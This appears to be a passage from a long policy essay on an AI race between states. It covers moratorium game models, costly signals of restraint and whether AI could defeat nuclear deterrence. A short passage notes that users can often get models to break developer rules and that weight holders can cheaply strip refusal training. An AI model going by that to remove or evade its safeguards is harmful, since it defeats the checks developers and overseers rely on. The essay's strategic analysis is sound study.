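- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

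If losing is less bad (W is 0.7 instead of 1), these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also lowers them.

The result changes when one state is far ahead. If C is 2 and the leader would win 95 per cent of the time with both states pausing, the leader pauses because it is likely to win without racing. The other state has little to lose, so it races, which raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent.

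In both models, states race when being first is worth much more than being second, when speed greatly improves their chances, and when the shared harm from racing is small. They slow down or pause when the opposite is true and they trust each other, or when the harm is so great that trust hardly matters.

If AI is controllable, states in the moratorium model have no reason to pause. When the risk of losing control, r, is zero, each state races as long as winning is at all better than losing. With a 1 per cent risk, evenly matched states would pause only if losing control were about 38 times as bad as winning is good. Some governments might judge human extinction to be that bad. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments increasingly worry about losing control, but solving alignment would presumably reverse that trend.

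The model leaves out war, the danger that matters most to state B. C does not include it, and neither state can attack the other. One could treat r roughly as the chance that racing starts a catastrophic war, but a figure anywhere near 15 per cent would be hard to defend if Burdette and Demelash are right.

### The racers' reply

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still refuse to stop. If the United States halts and China secretly continues, the United States falls behind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, any country that slows down alone becomes less secure. The formula leads to a race because it includes only relative power and leaves out the risk that racing will provoke an attack.

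*Against racing to AGI* lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, but even after that change, racing is the better choice for each state whatever its rival does. A lone racer gets 4 and the state left behind gets 0, while two states that hold back get 3 each. The paper answers that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because racing encourages the other side to race, and cooperation or deterrence can discourage it. This influence helps only if each side can find out what the other is doing.

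*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time there would be to respond to cheating. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets most of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If both countries pause and the follower then cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months after two. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. On these assumptions, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for almost 19 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would have no reason to enter the agreement.

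Gan's example relies heavily on fear of losing control. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating. If the risk of catastrophe is set to zero and nothing else changes, pausing is worth 2.8, racing 2.2 and successful cheating 4.2. Deterring cheating then requires a 70 per cent chance of catching it in time. The monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by about 2.7, far more than the 0.6 it gains from the agreement, so the pause never begins. These payoffs are invented, and they leave out the risk of preventive war, which would make a pause more valuable if it were included.

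The racers' reply is therefore stronger when AI is controllable, and it depends on how well states could verify a halt. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. Brundage also argues that knowing where chips are is not enough to know how they are being used, although he hopes that special hardware could eventually confirm this without revealing a country's secrets.

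## The case for reassuring rivals

If states can't verify a halt, state A may end up far ahead in AI whatever its rivals want. A could still try to make state B less afraid of how A will use its lead. B would attack because of what it expects from A, so changing those expectations might prevent a war even if A kept its AI.

### Three ways to prevent an attack

Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, points out that hostility between states is common but war is rare. An AI race might frighten B badly, but B will attack only if it thinks attacking is better than the alternatives. Mueller groups the ways of influencing that decision into three strategies: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

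To protect its AI projects, A could hide and harden its data centres, defend them against missiles and hackers, and build spares, some of them in allied countries. It might also destroy B's means of attack in advance, at the risk of starting a major war. A has to pay for most of these measures before anyone attacks, and some would slow its own research. It also has to defend many targets, because B can look for whatever weak point remains. Low odds of success won't deter B if an attempt costs almost nothing, as with some cyberattacks.

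Threats may require less of A, since it already has armed forces. But threatening to damage B's AI in return would not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might welcome the exchange, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. A has to threaten something worse, and B has to believe that A would do it.

Covert attacks undermine this strategy. A state couldn't bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might expect to get away with corrupting a training run or bribing an engineer, and then a threat of retaliation would hardly deter it. Even if A traced the sabotage to B, B might doubt that A would risk a major war over it. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, and he wants states to get better at identifying who carried them out.

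Reassurance reduces B's reason to attack at all, openly or in secret. Mueller cites Japan as a warning, because it launched a disastrous war in 1941 when its leaders saw no tolerable future without one. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. The United States could make peace look better to them by letting American and Chinese firms develop some AI together, or by being more open about its projects. Even a multinational project without China might help, if Beijing thought that America's allies would restrain it.

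Mueller doubts that reassurance will do much between the United States and China in the near term. Reputations change slowly, and foreigners tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. A state can also withdraw a reward once it has what it wants, so rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave well. Some measures conflict with the other strategies. A can't make its data centres both very secure and vulnerable enough to reassure B, and technology that it shares with B may help B attack.

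One of his suggestions is that the leading state should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its military power, which would require little sacrifice. But the US government has much less influence over beliefs about AGI's military effects than AI companies do, and the companies attract investment by promising dramatic results.

### What the leader would have to promise

Patell and Guest give the fullest account of how reassurance might work. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that reassurance would protect the United States from a war that would do it severe harm even if it won, in reply to critics who see reassurance as a concession to adversaries. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a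 nuclear war.

A promise of this kind faces the commitment problem, and Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that AI makes worse, one of which they call "power shift". A penalty that would hurt the United States today might have little effect once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The country's present conduct is also weak evidence of how it would behave then, because other countries can still constrain it.

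The other obstacle is "type shift". In game theory, a player's type is a characteristic that other players can't see. Here it is how much American leaders would want to use a decisive advantage against rivals, and it can change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may be succeeded by one who is less restrained, or may change their own mind as dominance gets closer. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of moderation would be weak evidence of how a leader would use it.

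### Four kinds of costly signal

Any government can say that it means no harm, so political scientists look for costly signals. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these signals by when a state bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, and losing face if it doesn't |
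| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Leaving assets with a third party that returns them only if the state shows restraint |

The troops and the base signal a willingness to fight, which is the subject of most research on signalling. Restraint is harder to show. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a dominant state might not need them. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promises, since it may prefer being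 an admired leader to being a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

Their appendices contain a simple game that shows why money spent in advance doesn't help. A is either restrained or aggressive, and B can't tell which. A can send a signal that costs it m. B then either fights a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or lets A get a decisive advantage. An aggressive A would gain V from using that advantage against B, while a restrained A would gain nothing.

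Suppose V is 100 and c is 40, and that B will attack unless A sends the signal. If the signal is a sunk cost, an aggressive A will accept a cost of up to 140, because it avoids a war and can then dominate B. A restrained A will accept only 40, because it gains only peace. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A therefore also deters a restrained one, and B learns nothing from seeing A bear it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

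Tying hands can work, but only if m is at least as large as V. In this example, A would have to face a penalty of 100 or more for breaking its word. B still wouldn't learn whether A was aggressive, but it wouldn't need to, since even an aggressive A would do better by keeping the promise. The same condition applies to reducible costs. The practical problem is finding a penalty that is as large as the gains from dominating a great power and that A would still feel after it had won.

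Patell and Guest also work out how much type shift B could tolerate. If p is the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gets its advantage, B will hold off only if

p ≤ c / L

where L is B's loss from being trampled. If L is 160, four times the cost of war, B will attack once it puts the chance of such a change above 25 per cent. (Strictly, this matters only if the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to restrain A's new leaders. If it exceeds whatever they would gain, they will keep the promise too.)

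### Removing the ability to break the promise

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. A might build AI systems that lacked the skills to design a disarming weapon, or that refused to design one even if A's leaders ordered it. If B were certain the guarantee would hold, it would not have to care who governed A or how powerful A became.

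B would have good reasons not to be certain. It would have to check every advanced system it knew about and make sure A had no secret ones, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the country. A could use AI for ordinary science and then turn the inventions into weapons without further AI help. A could also build a successor without the guarantee, using a system that had it.

Controllable AI would solve only part of this. Today, users can often get models to do things their developers meant to forbid, so a reliable refusal would be an advance. But the better A can control its AI, the more easily it can remove the refusal later. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can cheaply undo the usual training to refuse requests. Making the refusal permanent would also be dangerous, because people may need to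 correct an AI system's goals after an accident, and someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

### Measures that need no new technology

Patell and Guest think the United States could begin some less ambitious measures soon, and they expect it to need several at once. Diplomacy is the easiest. Private assurances are weak evidence of American intentions because they are easy to give, but regular talks would let American officials learn whether anyone believed the assurances, and would give China fresh evidence each time the leadership changed. American officials could also emphasise uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases.

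AI developers write model specifications, documents that set out how they want their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents, a principle the United States has already endorsed in the UN Charter. Developers could do this now as a statement of intent, but guaranteeing that every American system would always obey the rule would need technology that does not yet exist.

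The government could back up the sovereignty rule with checks on its own use of AI. It could require an audit whenever someone removed the rule from a system, let very few people use the altered version, and change the specification only through a public process. These checks would not stop a determined president, but they would slow the president down and let other people see what was happening.

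Patell and Guest also want more oversight of secret weapons. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive projects in Special Access Programs, and for some of these it can brief only a handful of congressional committee leaders and staff. It could give up that exemption for weapons developed with AI, and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But either step might persuade China that the United States was about to acquire frightening new weapons.

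Appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty might help a little, and so might requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning any surprise attack intended to prevent retaliation. But American governments have often found ways around Congress. They argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" that had to end within 60 days, and that strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. A new law would need careful wording, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. One bill from 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress would also have to close loopholes for covert action, which a president can sometimes reveal to only eight congressional leaders.

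These steps would be most useful for showing what American leaders currently intend. They would do less to address the shift in power, because the penalty for ignoring them is mostly political, and a government that had just achieved world dominance might be popular enough at home to avoid it.

### Measures that need inventions

Stronger assurances would depend on technology that is still missing or untested. One proposal is to build limits into AI chips so that they can't run systems with certain dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the hardware might take several years to develop. Even then, a system within the limits could do general research that led to new weapons.

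They discuss three other mechanisms, all of which they call speculative:

- **Escrow.** The United States would place something valuable beyond its control and lose it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest favour AI chips in a foreign country, which Americans could use remotely but the host could seize or destroy.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s.
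- **Automatic degradation.** If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would disable important American assets, for example by cutting off power to military data centres.

Escrow is the least novel option, since American companies already run data centres abroad. It also avoids the problem of when to return the deposit, because the chips could stay abroad indefinitely. But the deposit might have to be enormous to matter to a country that AI had made rich. Patell and Guest suggest historical artefacts as possible collateral, because AI would not make them more plentiful. A powerful United States might also take its property back by force, but it would have to seize the chips before the host could destroy them and attack its rival at the same moment.

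Active shields would reassure B only if they made up a large part of A's arsenal and A couldn't secretly build other weapons. They would also have to identify attacks correctly, even though A might fake an attack to unlock its weapons and B might try to hide a real one to keep them locked. In a simpler version, a missile would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, so it would only have to track its location. But a nuclear missile with that restriction couldn't retaliate against the rival either, and A would probably not accept that restriction on the forces it relied on for deterrence.

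Automatic degradation has a loose precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one of the parties reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The equivalent for AI would be far riskier, because a false alarm or a rival's forged evidence of a strike could cripple American defences. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they are far from sure that it should.

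### Making rivals less vulnerable to a breakthrough

A state may also worry less about a rival's intentions if it expects to survive whatever the rival's AI can do. Mazarr builds on this idea in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM.

Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Mazarr emphasizes resilience most, so that an attacker would expect its victim to survive and strike back. He wants to disperse and defend data centres, and to prepare the whole country for disruption through much better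 cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice in operating when systems fail.

Patell and Guest's promise covers how the United States would use a decisive advantage, while Mazarr's covers AI that is still under development. Mazarr's promise is useful against the danger that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, which is that the leading state attacks to preserve its monopoly.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that its benefits will often take years to reach factories and armies. If so, no single moment would offer anyone complete dominance, and leaders would see little reason for a desperate attack. He published the essay in February 2026, before the sharp acceleration that Amodei described in September. The benefits may still reach factories and armies slowly when research speeds up, but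 governments have less time to build the resilience that his strategy relies on. He thinks the strategy would also help absorb the shock of a more sudden change.

Parts of Mazarr's proposal may also alarm China. He wants transparency about American policy but would conceal parts of the AI industry, and hidden data centres would make American promises harder to check. China might also struggle to tell an effort to avoid falling behind from an effort to win.

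Frelinger and Mueller put even more weight on surviving an AI race. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against the new military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. The aim is to get through the race with as many choices open as possible, rather than to win it or slow it down.

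In Mueller's classification, this is mostly protection. It makes an attack on American AI less promising, and it gives the United States less reason to attack a Chinese project, because a Chinese breakthrough would be less dangerous. In Fearon's terms, if a state can withstand its rival's success, q, its future chance of winning a war, does not fall very far. The strategy therefore mainly reassures the country that adopts it. China would need similar protection to feel safer about American AI, and the United States would have to tolerate Chinese defences that reduced the American advantage.

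A later RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", is meant to keep more options available. According to Clark (2026, *Import AI 473*), it includes building technology to verify possible agreements. Several of Patell and Guest's proposals would need such technology. But one of the strategy's stated aims is to secure American geopolitical advantage, so Chinese readers may not find it very reassuring.

### Whether any promise can hold

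One objection is that nobody could enforce a promise against a state that had become unbeatable. Patell and Guest largely accept this for the hardest case, in which China is sure that the United States would get a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They think promises would then be very difficult to make credible without major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs.

They answer that a real rival will be unsure on both points. The United States therefore only has to keep the perceived danger low enough that war looks worse. It doesn't have to prove its good intentions beyond doubt. The assurances also don't have to last forever if China expects to catch up eventually.

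The earlier example shows how much this could help. B attacks if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that A will gain a decisive advantage and use it without restraint. If B is certain that A will gain the advantage, it must be at least 75 per cent confident of A's restraint to hold off. Suppose instead that B sees a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70 per cent chance that A will get it if so. B then puts the chance of A gaining the advantage at 42 per cent, and will hold off if it is only about 40 per cent confident of A's restraint, which modest measures might achieve.

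But as A gets closer to success, B will probably doubt the technology less. If both of B's estimates rose to 95 per cent, it would again need to be more than 70 per cent confident of A's restraint. Reassurance is therefore easiest while the danger seems remote and few politicians see the need for it. A government that waited for a crisis would have to build trust quickly with a rival already considering an attack.

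A promise of restraint also covers only threats to a rival's survival, not the harsh peace that the declining state fears in Fearon's model. A superintelligent America could leave China intact and still get its way on trade, technology and disputed territory. A nuclear-armed state might accept that because war would be far worse, and in that case a promise about survival would address the fear most likely to make it attack. Taiwan is a harder case. Patell and Guest observe that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as the defence of another country, and that it could justify trampling a rival in the same way. Chinese leaders could easily imagine that argument being applied to Taiwan.

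Anyone who finds these assurances too weak could try to prevent any state from gaining a decisive advantage. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries would also deliberately put themselves in a position of "mutually assured compute destruction", each able to destroy the others' computing power. Rivals would not have to trust an unbeatable state, but the United States would have to give up the lead it could keep under a policy of restraint.

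## Could controllable AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

State A can threaten state B's survival only if it can escape B's nuclear retaliation. If it can't, B is safe from conquest even when A has far better AI, and the two states have much less to fight over. A would need either a "splendid" first strike, which destroys B's whole arsenal, or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack to escape retaliation. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either and expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting states like B.

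Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They added a third possibility, that A could cut the networks that carry B's order to retaliate.

### Finding and destroying every weapon

In a splendid first strike, A would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Fearon points out that this would take thousands of uncertain steps that A could never rehearse against the real target. Engineers can learn from experience how often an air traffic system fails, but nobody has experience of disarming a nuclear power. The strike might work, but A's leaders would have no good way to estimate the odds.

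Submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks radar, that the oceans are noisy and getting noisier, and that modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help A find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. B could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so A would have to find every submarine.

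Missile trucks are easier to find, because governments already have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and AI is good at searching images. But Lalwani notes that B can hide its trucks under netting, move them at night or in cloudy weather, and build decoys. None of this requires advanced AI. B could also choose its patrol routes at random. Fearon observes that no system, however intelligent, can predict a coin toss that a general makes in private.

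Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, gives a deeper reason for doubt in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains that Geist thinks no number of sensors and computers could show everything on a battlefield, although many military planners have hoped otherwise. Some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, so A needs a theory about which data to distrust. More data can't supply that theory, because A doesn't know whether to trust the new data either. In a radio interview carried by KBIA (2023), Geist said that a bigger computer can't make up for missing knowledge.

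The other reason, from computer science, is that working out the positions of B's forces from sensor readings could take far too long to help someone plan an attack. Many different arrangements of those forces could produce the same readings. Extra readings rule some arrangements out, but they also make the calculation harder, and the work can grow faster than any computer's capacity to do it.

Lin adds two qualifications. The result about computing time applies to the worst case, and real situations may be easier. A might also manage with an approximate answer, which usually takes much less computing. But approximations rely on simplifying assumptions, which B can try to make false. A review in Insight Turkey describes how decoys and synthetic signals exploit the shortcuts such systems use. B also knows its own forces better than A does, so it can test its tricks in advance, while A has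 to guess what they are.

Geist's mathematics therefore doesn't prove that a disarming strike is impossible. The stronger argument is that B can easily keep changing the problem, and A can't check its answer until it attacks.

### How many warheads would survive

Suppose B has 200 warheads, and that A has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
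|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.0035% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

A weapon that works 95 per cent of the time would leave B with about 10 warheads, though that reliability is very good by ordinary military standards. Even if the weapon worked 99.9 per cent of the time, A would have almost a one in five chance of facing retaliation.

In reality the failures would not be independent, partly because warheads travel together. If B keeps its 200 warheads on ten submarines, 20 on each, and A has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, the average number of surviving warheads is still 10. But the chance that none survives rises from almost nothing to 60 per cent, and if any submarine survives, A faces at least 20 warheads.

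A's attacks would also rely on the same software and the same judgements about which targets are decoys. Suppose the figure of 99.9 per cent holds if A's AI has identified B's decoys correctly, but there is a one in ten chance that it has not, in which case half of B's arsenal survives. The chance of complete success falls only from 82 to 74 per cent, but the average number of survivors rises from 0.2 to about 10. A's leaders would need to know whether the chance of error was really one in ten, rather than one in a hundred or one in two. No test could establish this, and although a controllable AI would presumably report the uncertainty honestly, that would not make the decision easier.

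Strategists disagree about how much an imperfect strike would be worth. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would do so much damage that "winning" would mean nothing. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The nuclear model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is closer to the second view. If A has an 82 per cent chance of complete success, and the strike has few downsides for A apart from retaliation, then attacking is the better choice in the model whenever the prize is worth more than about 22 per cent of the damage from retaliation. Few real leaders would take that gamble in peacetime. Winter-Levy notes that they know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad life would be if a rival won the race to AGI.

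### Stopping the missiles, or the order to launch them

A missile defence would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help predict a missile's path and pick out the real warheads, but it would have to learn what the decoys look like from data on B's missile tests, which B can falsify.

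B has other ways around a shield. Fearon suggests missiles that change course at random in flight, which would quickly overwhelm the defence's calculations if B launched enough of them. If B feared that A might hack the missiles after launch, it could program them beforehand on computers with no outside connection and send no further instructions, though that would also be dangerous.

A state can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon also points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and hide them there. If AI made submarines easy to find in the ocean, a state could put its missile submarines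 in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Some of these measures would make the world more dangerous, but A can't rule them all out.

Attacking B's command networks looks more promising for A, because AI is already good at finding software flaws. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. But nuclear states can isolate their most important systems from other networks (air-gapping) and keep backups that run different software. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. A also can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and B might mistake the test for the start of a war.

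A successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation, so A would still have to destroy the weapons before B restored its communications. Even if B's government could never contact its forces again, they might still retaliate. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate.

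### The case that AI could do it

Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence might overcome all this. A summary of the argument in *AGI as National Security* mentions advanced sensor networks and swarms of autonomous drones as ways to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the leader could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, today's countermeasures are only partly reassuring, because B would also need to counter whatever A invented next. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and assumes the leader's total dominance. Its conclusion that nothing like a second strike restrains an AGI race depends on that assumption, so it can't be used as evidence against Fearon.

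*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines and keep them in service until late in the century. In this scenario, before the last submarine went on its first patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

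They offer this as an illustration and say they are not forecasting. Still, AI has produced similar jumps in other fields. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, estimates that at the earlier rate of progress, researchers would not have predicted protein structures as accurately as DeepMind's AlphaFold does until the 2070s. Weapons programmes move much more slowly, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

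Protein folding suits AI because researchers can compare a predicted structure with a measured one. Pruet and colleagues conclude from this that deep learning can solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. An attacker can measure its success at some parts of a first strike. The US Navy, for example, could practise finding its own submarines, and a system that found those would probably do well against noisier foreign ones. But A can't measure how well the complete attack would work against countermeasures that B has kept secret.

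Generous and colleagues also recommend something close to Fearon's remedy. They want the United States to prepare many ways of retaliating, including some it developed but never deployed, and they think constant innovation could probably always preserve its ability to respond. They acknowledge that this might start a destabilising arms race.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear forces have been protected so far by the expense of countering them, rather than by physics. If B can build a missile for $1 million and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, B can outbuild A's defences. But much of the price of a missile or satellite comes from engineering, testing and paperwork, and Pimpale expects AI to be able to do most of that work by the mid-2030s. If A's interceptors fell to $100,000 and B's missiles still cost $1 million,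 A could outbuild B. A could also afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to look for submarines. More accurate missiles would let A use smaller warheads that killed tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which Pimpale thinks would make it easier for leaders to contemplate an attack.

The weak point is decoys. If each of B's missiles releases nine convincing decoys along with its warhead, A needs ten interceptors per missile, at a total cost of $1 million, and loses its advantage. Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem by hitting missiles before they release anything. But only those passing overhead at the time could do this, so A would need an enormous number. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of the argument, describes a system with about 100,000.

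That version also describes a surprise attack in peacetime, which would be much easier for A. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and most countries have only some of their submarines at sea. Almost all of B's nuclear weapons would then be in known places, and A would have to find only a few submarines. Missiles fired from close to B's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before B's leaders had decided what to do. The attack would require far fewer of Fearon's thousands of steps. His argument is about a state with "well-postured" nuclear forces, which may not describe a state that keeps its missile trucks in garrisons.

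### Whether countermeasures could keep up

Most of the reassuring arguments depend on B having time to respond. Winter-Levy says what matters most is how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If A gains an advantage faster than B adapts, B goes through a "window of vulnerability". Something like this happened during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet Union was rather slow to adapt. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike. But Pimpale notes that in the 1980s many Americans thought their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. A secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new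 type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

An intelligence explosion could open such a window much more suddenly, but satellites, interceptors and underwater drones would still need factories and launch sites. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need another two to five years before it could carry out a disarming strike, and expects the pace of physical experiments to limit how much AI can speed up the work. B could watch much of the construction and respond while it was under way.

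Software advances, by contrast, would be invisible to B. A might use a new system to reanalyse satellite images and intercepted signals it already has, and learn within days where B's missile trucks go. It might find a flaw in B's command network just as quickly. The most dangerous result of a fast intelligence explosion would therefore be better military intelligence combined with better cyberattacks, used against a country that keeps most of its forces at home.

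B could protect itself from this without advanced AI by keeping more submarines at sea and moving its trucks around. It could move the trucks within days if it had a reason to. If it expected no warning, it would have to do so all the time, which is expensive and makes accidents more likely.

A's own institutions would slow it down too. Commanders would have to change their plans and train people to carry out the new ones. Lalwani asks what a president would do on hearing that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might doubt the system, or believe it and still refuse to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. These doubts would probably fade if the system had been right about everything else for years, but a very fast intelligence explosion would leave little time to build such a record.

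Fearon's conclusion is therefore most secure if AI progress is gradual or B takes precautions early. Nobody can show that it would hold against a superintelligence with several years' lead over a careless rival. Fearon accepts that anyone can defeat the argument by imagining an AGI with unlimited abilities. For example, an AI that could control the minds of B's generals would defeat any deterrent, but Fearon thinks such an AI would also create much bigger problems.

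### Advantages short of conquest

A could gain a great deal without conquering B. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

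Suppose that nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for each side. A demands a change of government in B. B would lose 60 by giving in, and A would lose 10 by backing down. B should therefore be willing to run up to a 60 per cent risk of war before it gives in, but A should stop at 10 per cent. Better drones or a richer economy would not change these figures. A can have the advantage in a dispute over something less vital to B. If A wants a trade concession that would be a loss of only 5 for B, and A would still lose 10 by backing down, A should be willing to run a greater risk than B.

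AI could help A in the auction without enabling a splendid first strike. If it reduced A's expected damage in a nuclear war from 100 to 15, A would accept a risk of about 67 per cent and could outbid B even in a dispute over B's government. Damage limitation therefore matters even if A could not destroy every warhead. Fearon expects B to respond by building more weapons or hiding them better until the threatened damage was high again. That would restore deterrence, but it would also mean an arms race.

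Fearon concedes most about conventional war over limited territory. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. On balance, though, Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory.

Cyber operations could make both sides more cautious, since neither would know whether its own systems would work when needed. But if A alone could clear enemy malware from its networks while disabling B's networks, Fearon thinks this could greatly strengthen A's conventional forces, at least in the short run, though he doesn't know whether it is realistic.

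Economic growth gives a state limited leverage over a nuclear power. Winter-Levy says the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet neither country can make North Korea give up what it values most. Sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have at best a mixed record against nuclear-armed states. Even without nuclear weapons, the Taliban outlasted a far richer and more advanced opponent.

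Persuasion might be the best way to defeat a nuclear deterrent, because a government can't deter an attack that its own citizens don't recognise. Fearon sees no defence against an AI that could quickly persuade a large majority of people of any opinion its owner chose, but he considers such an AI fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

### What leaders might fear in a crisis

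Nuclear deterrence can fail even if neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate in a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the mere impression that a rival can find hidden nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. This warning doesn't establish what officials in Washington and Beijing currently believe, but a crisis could change their beliefs quickly.

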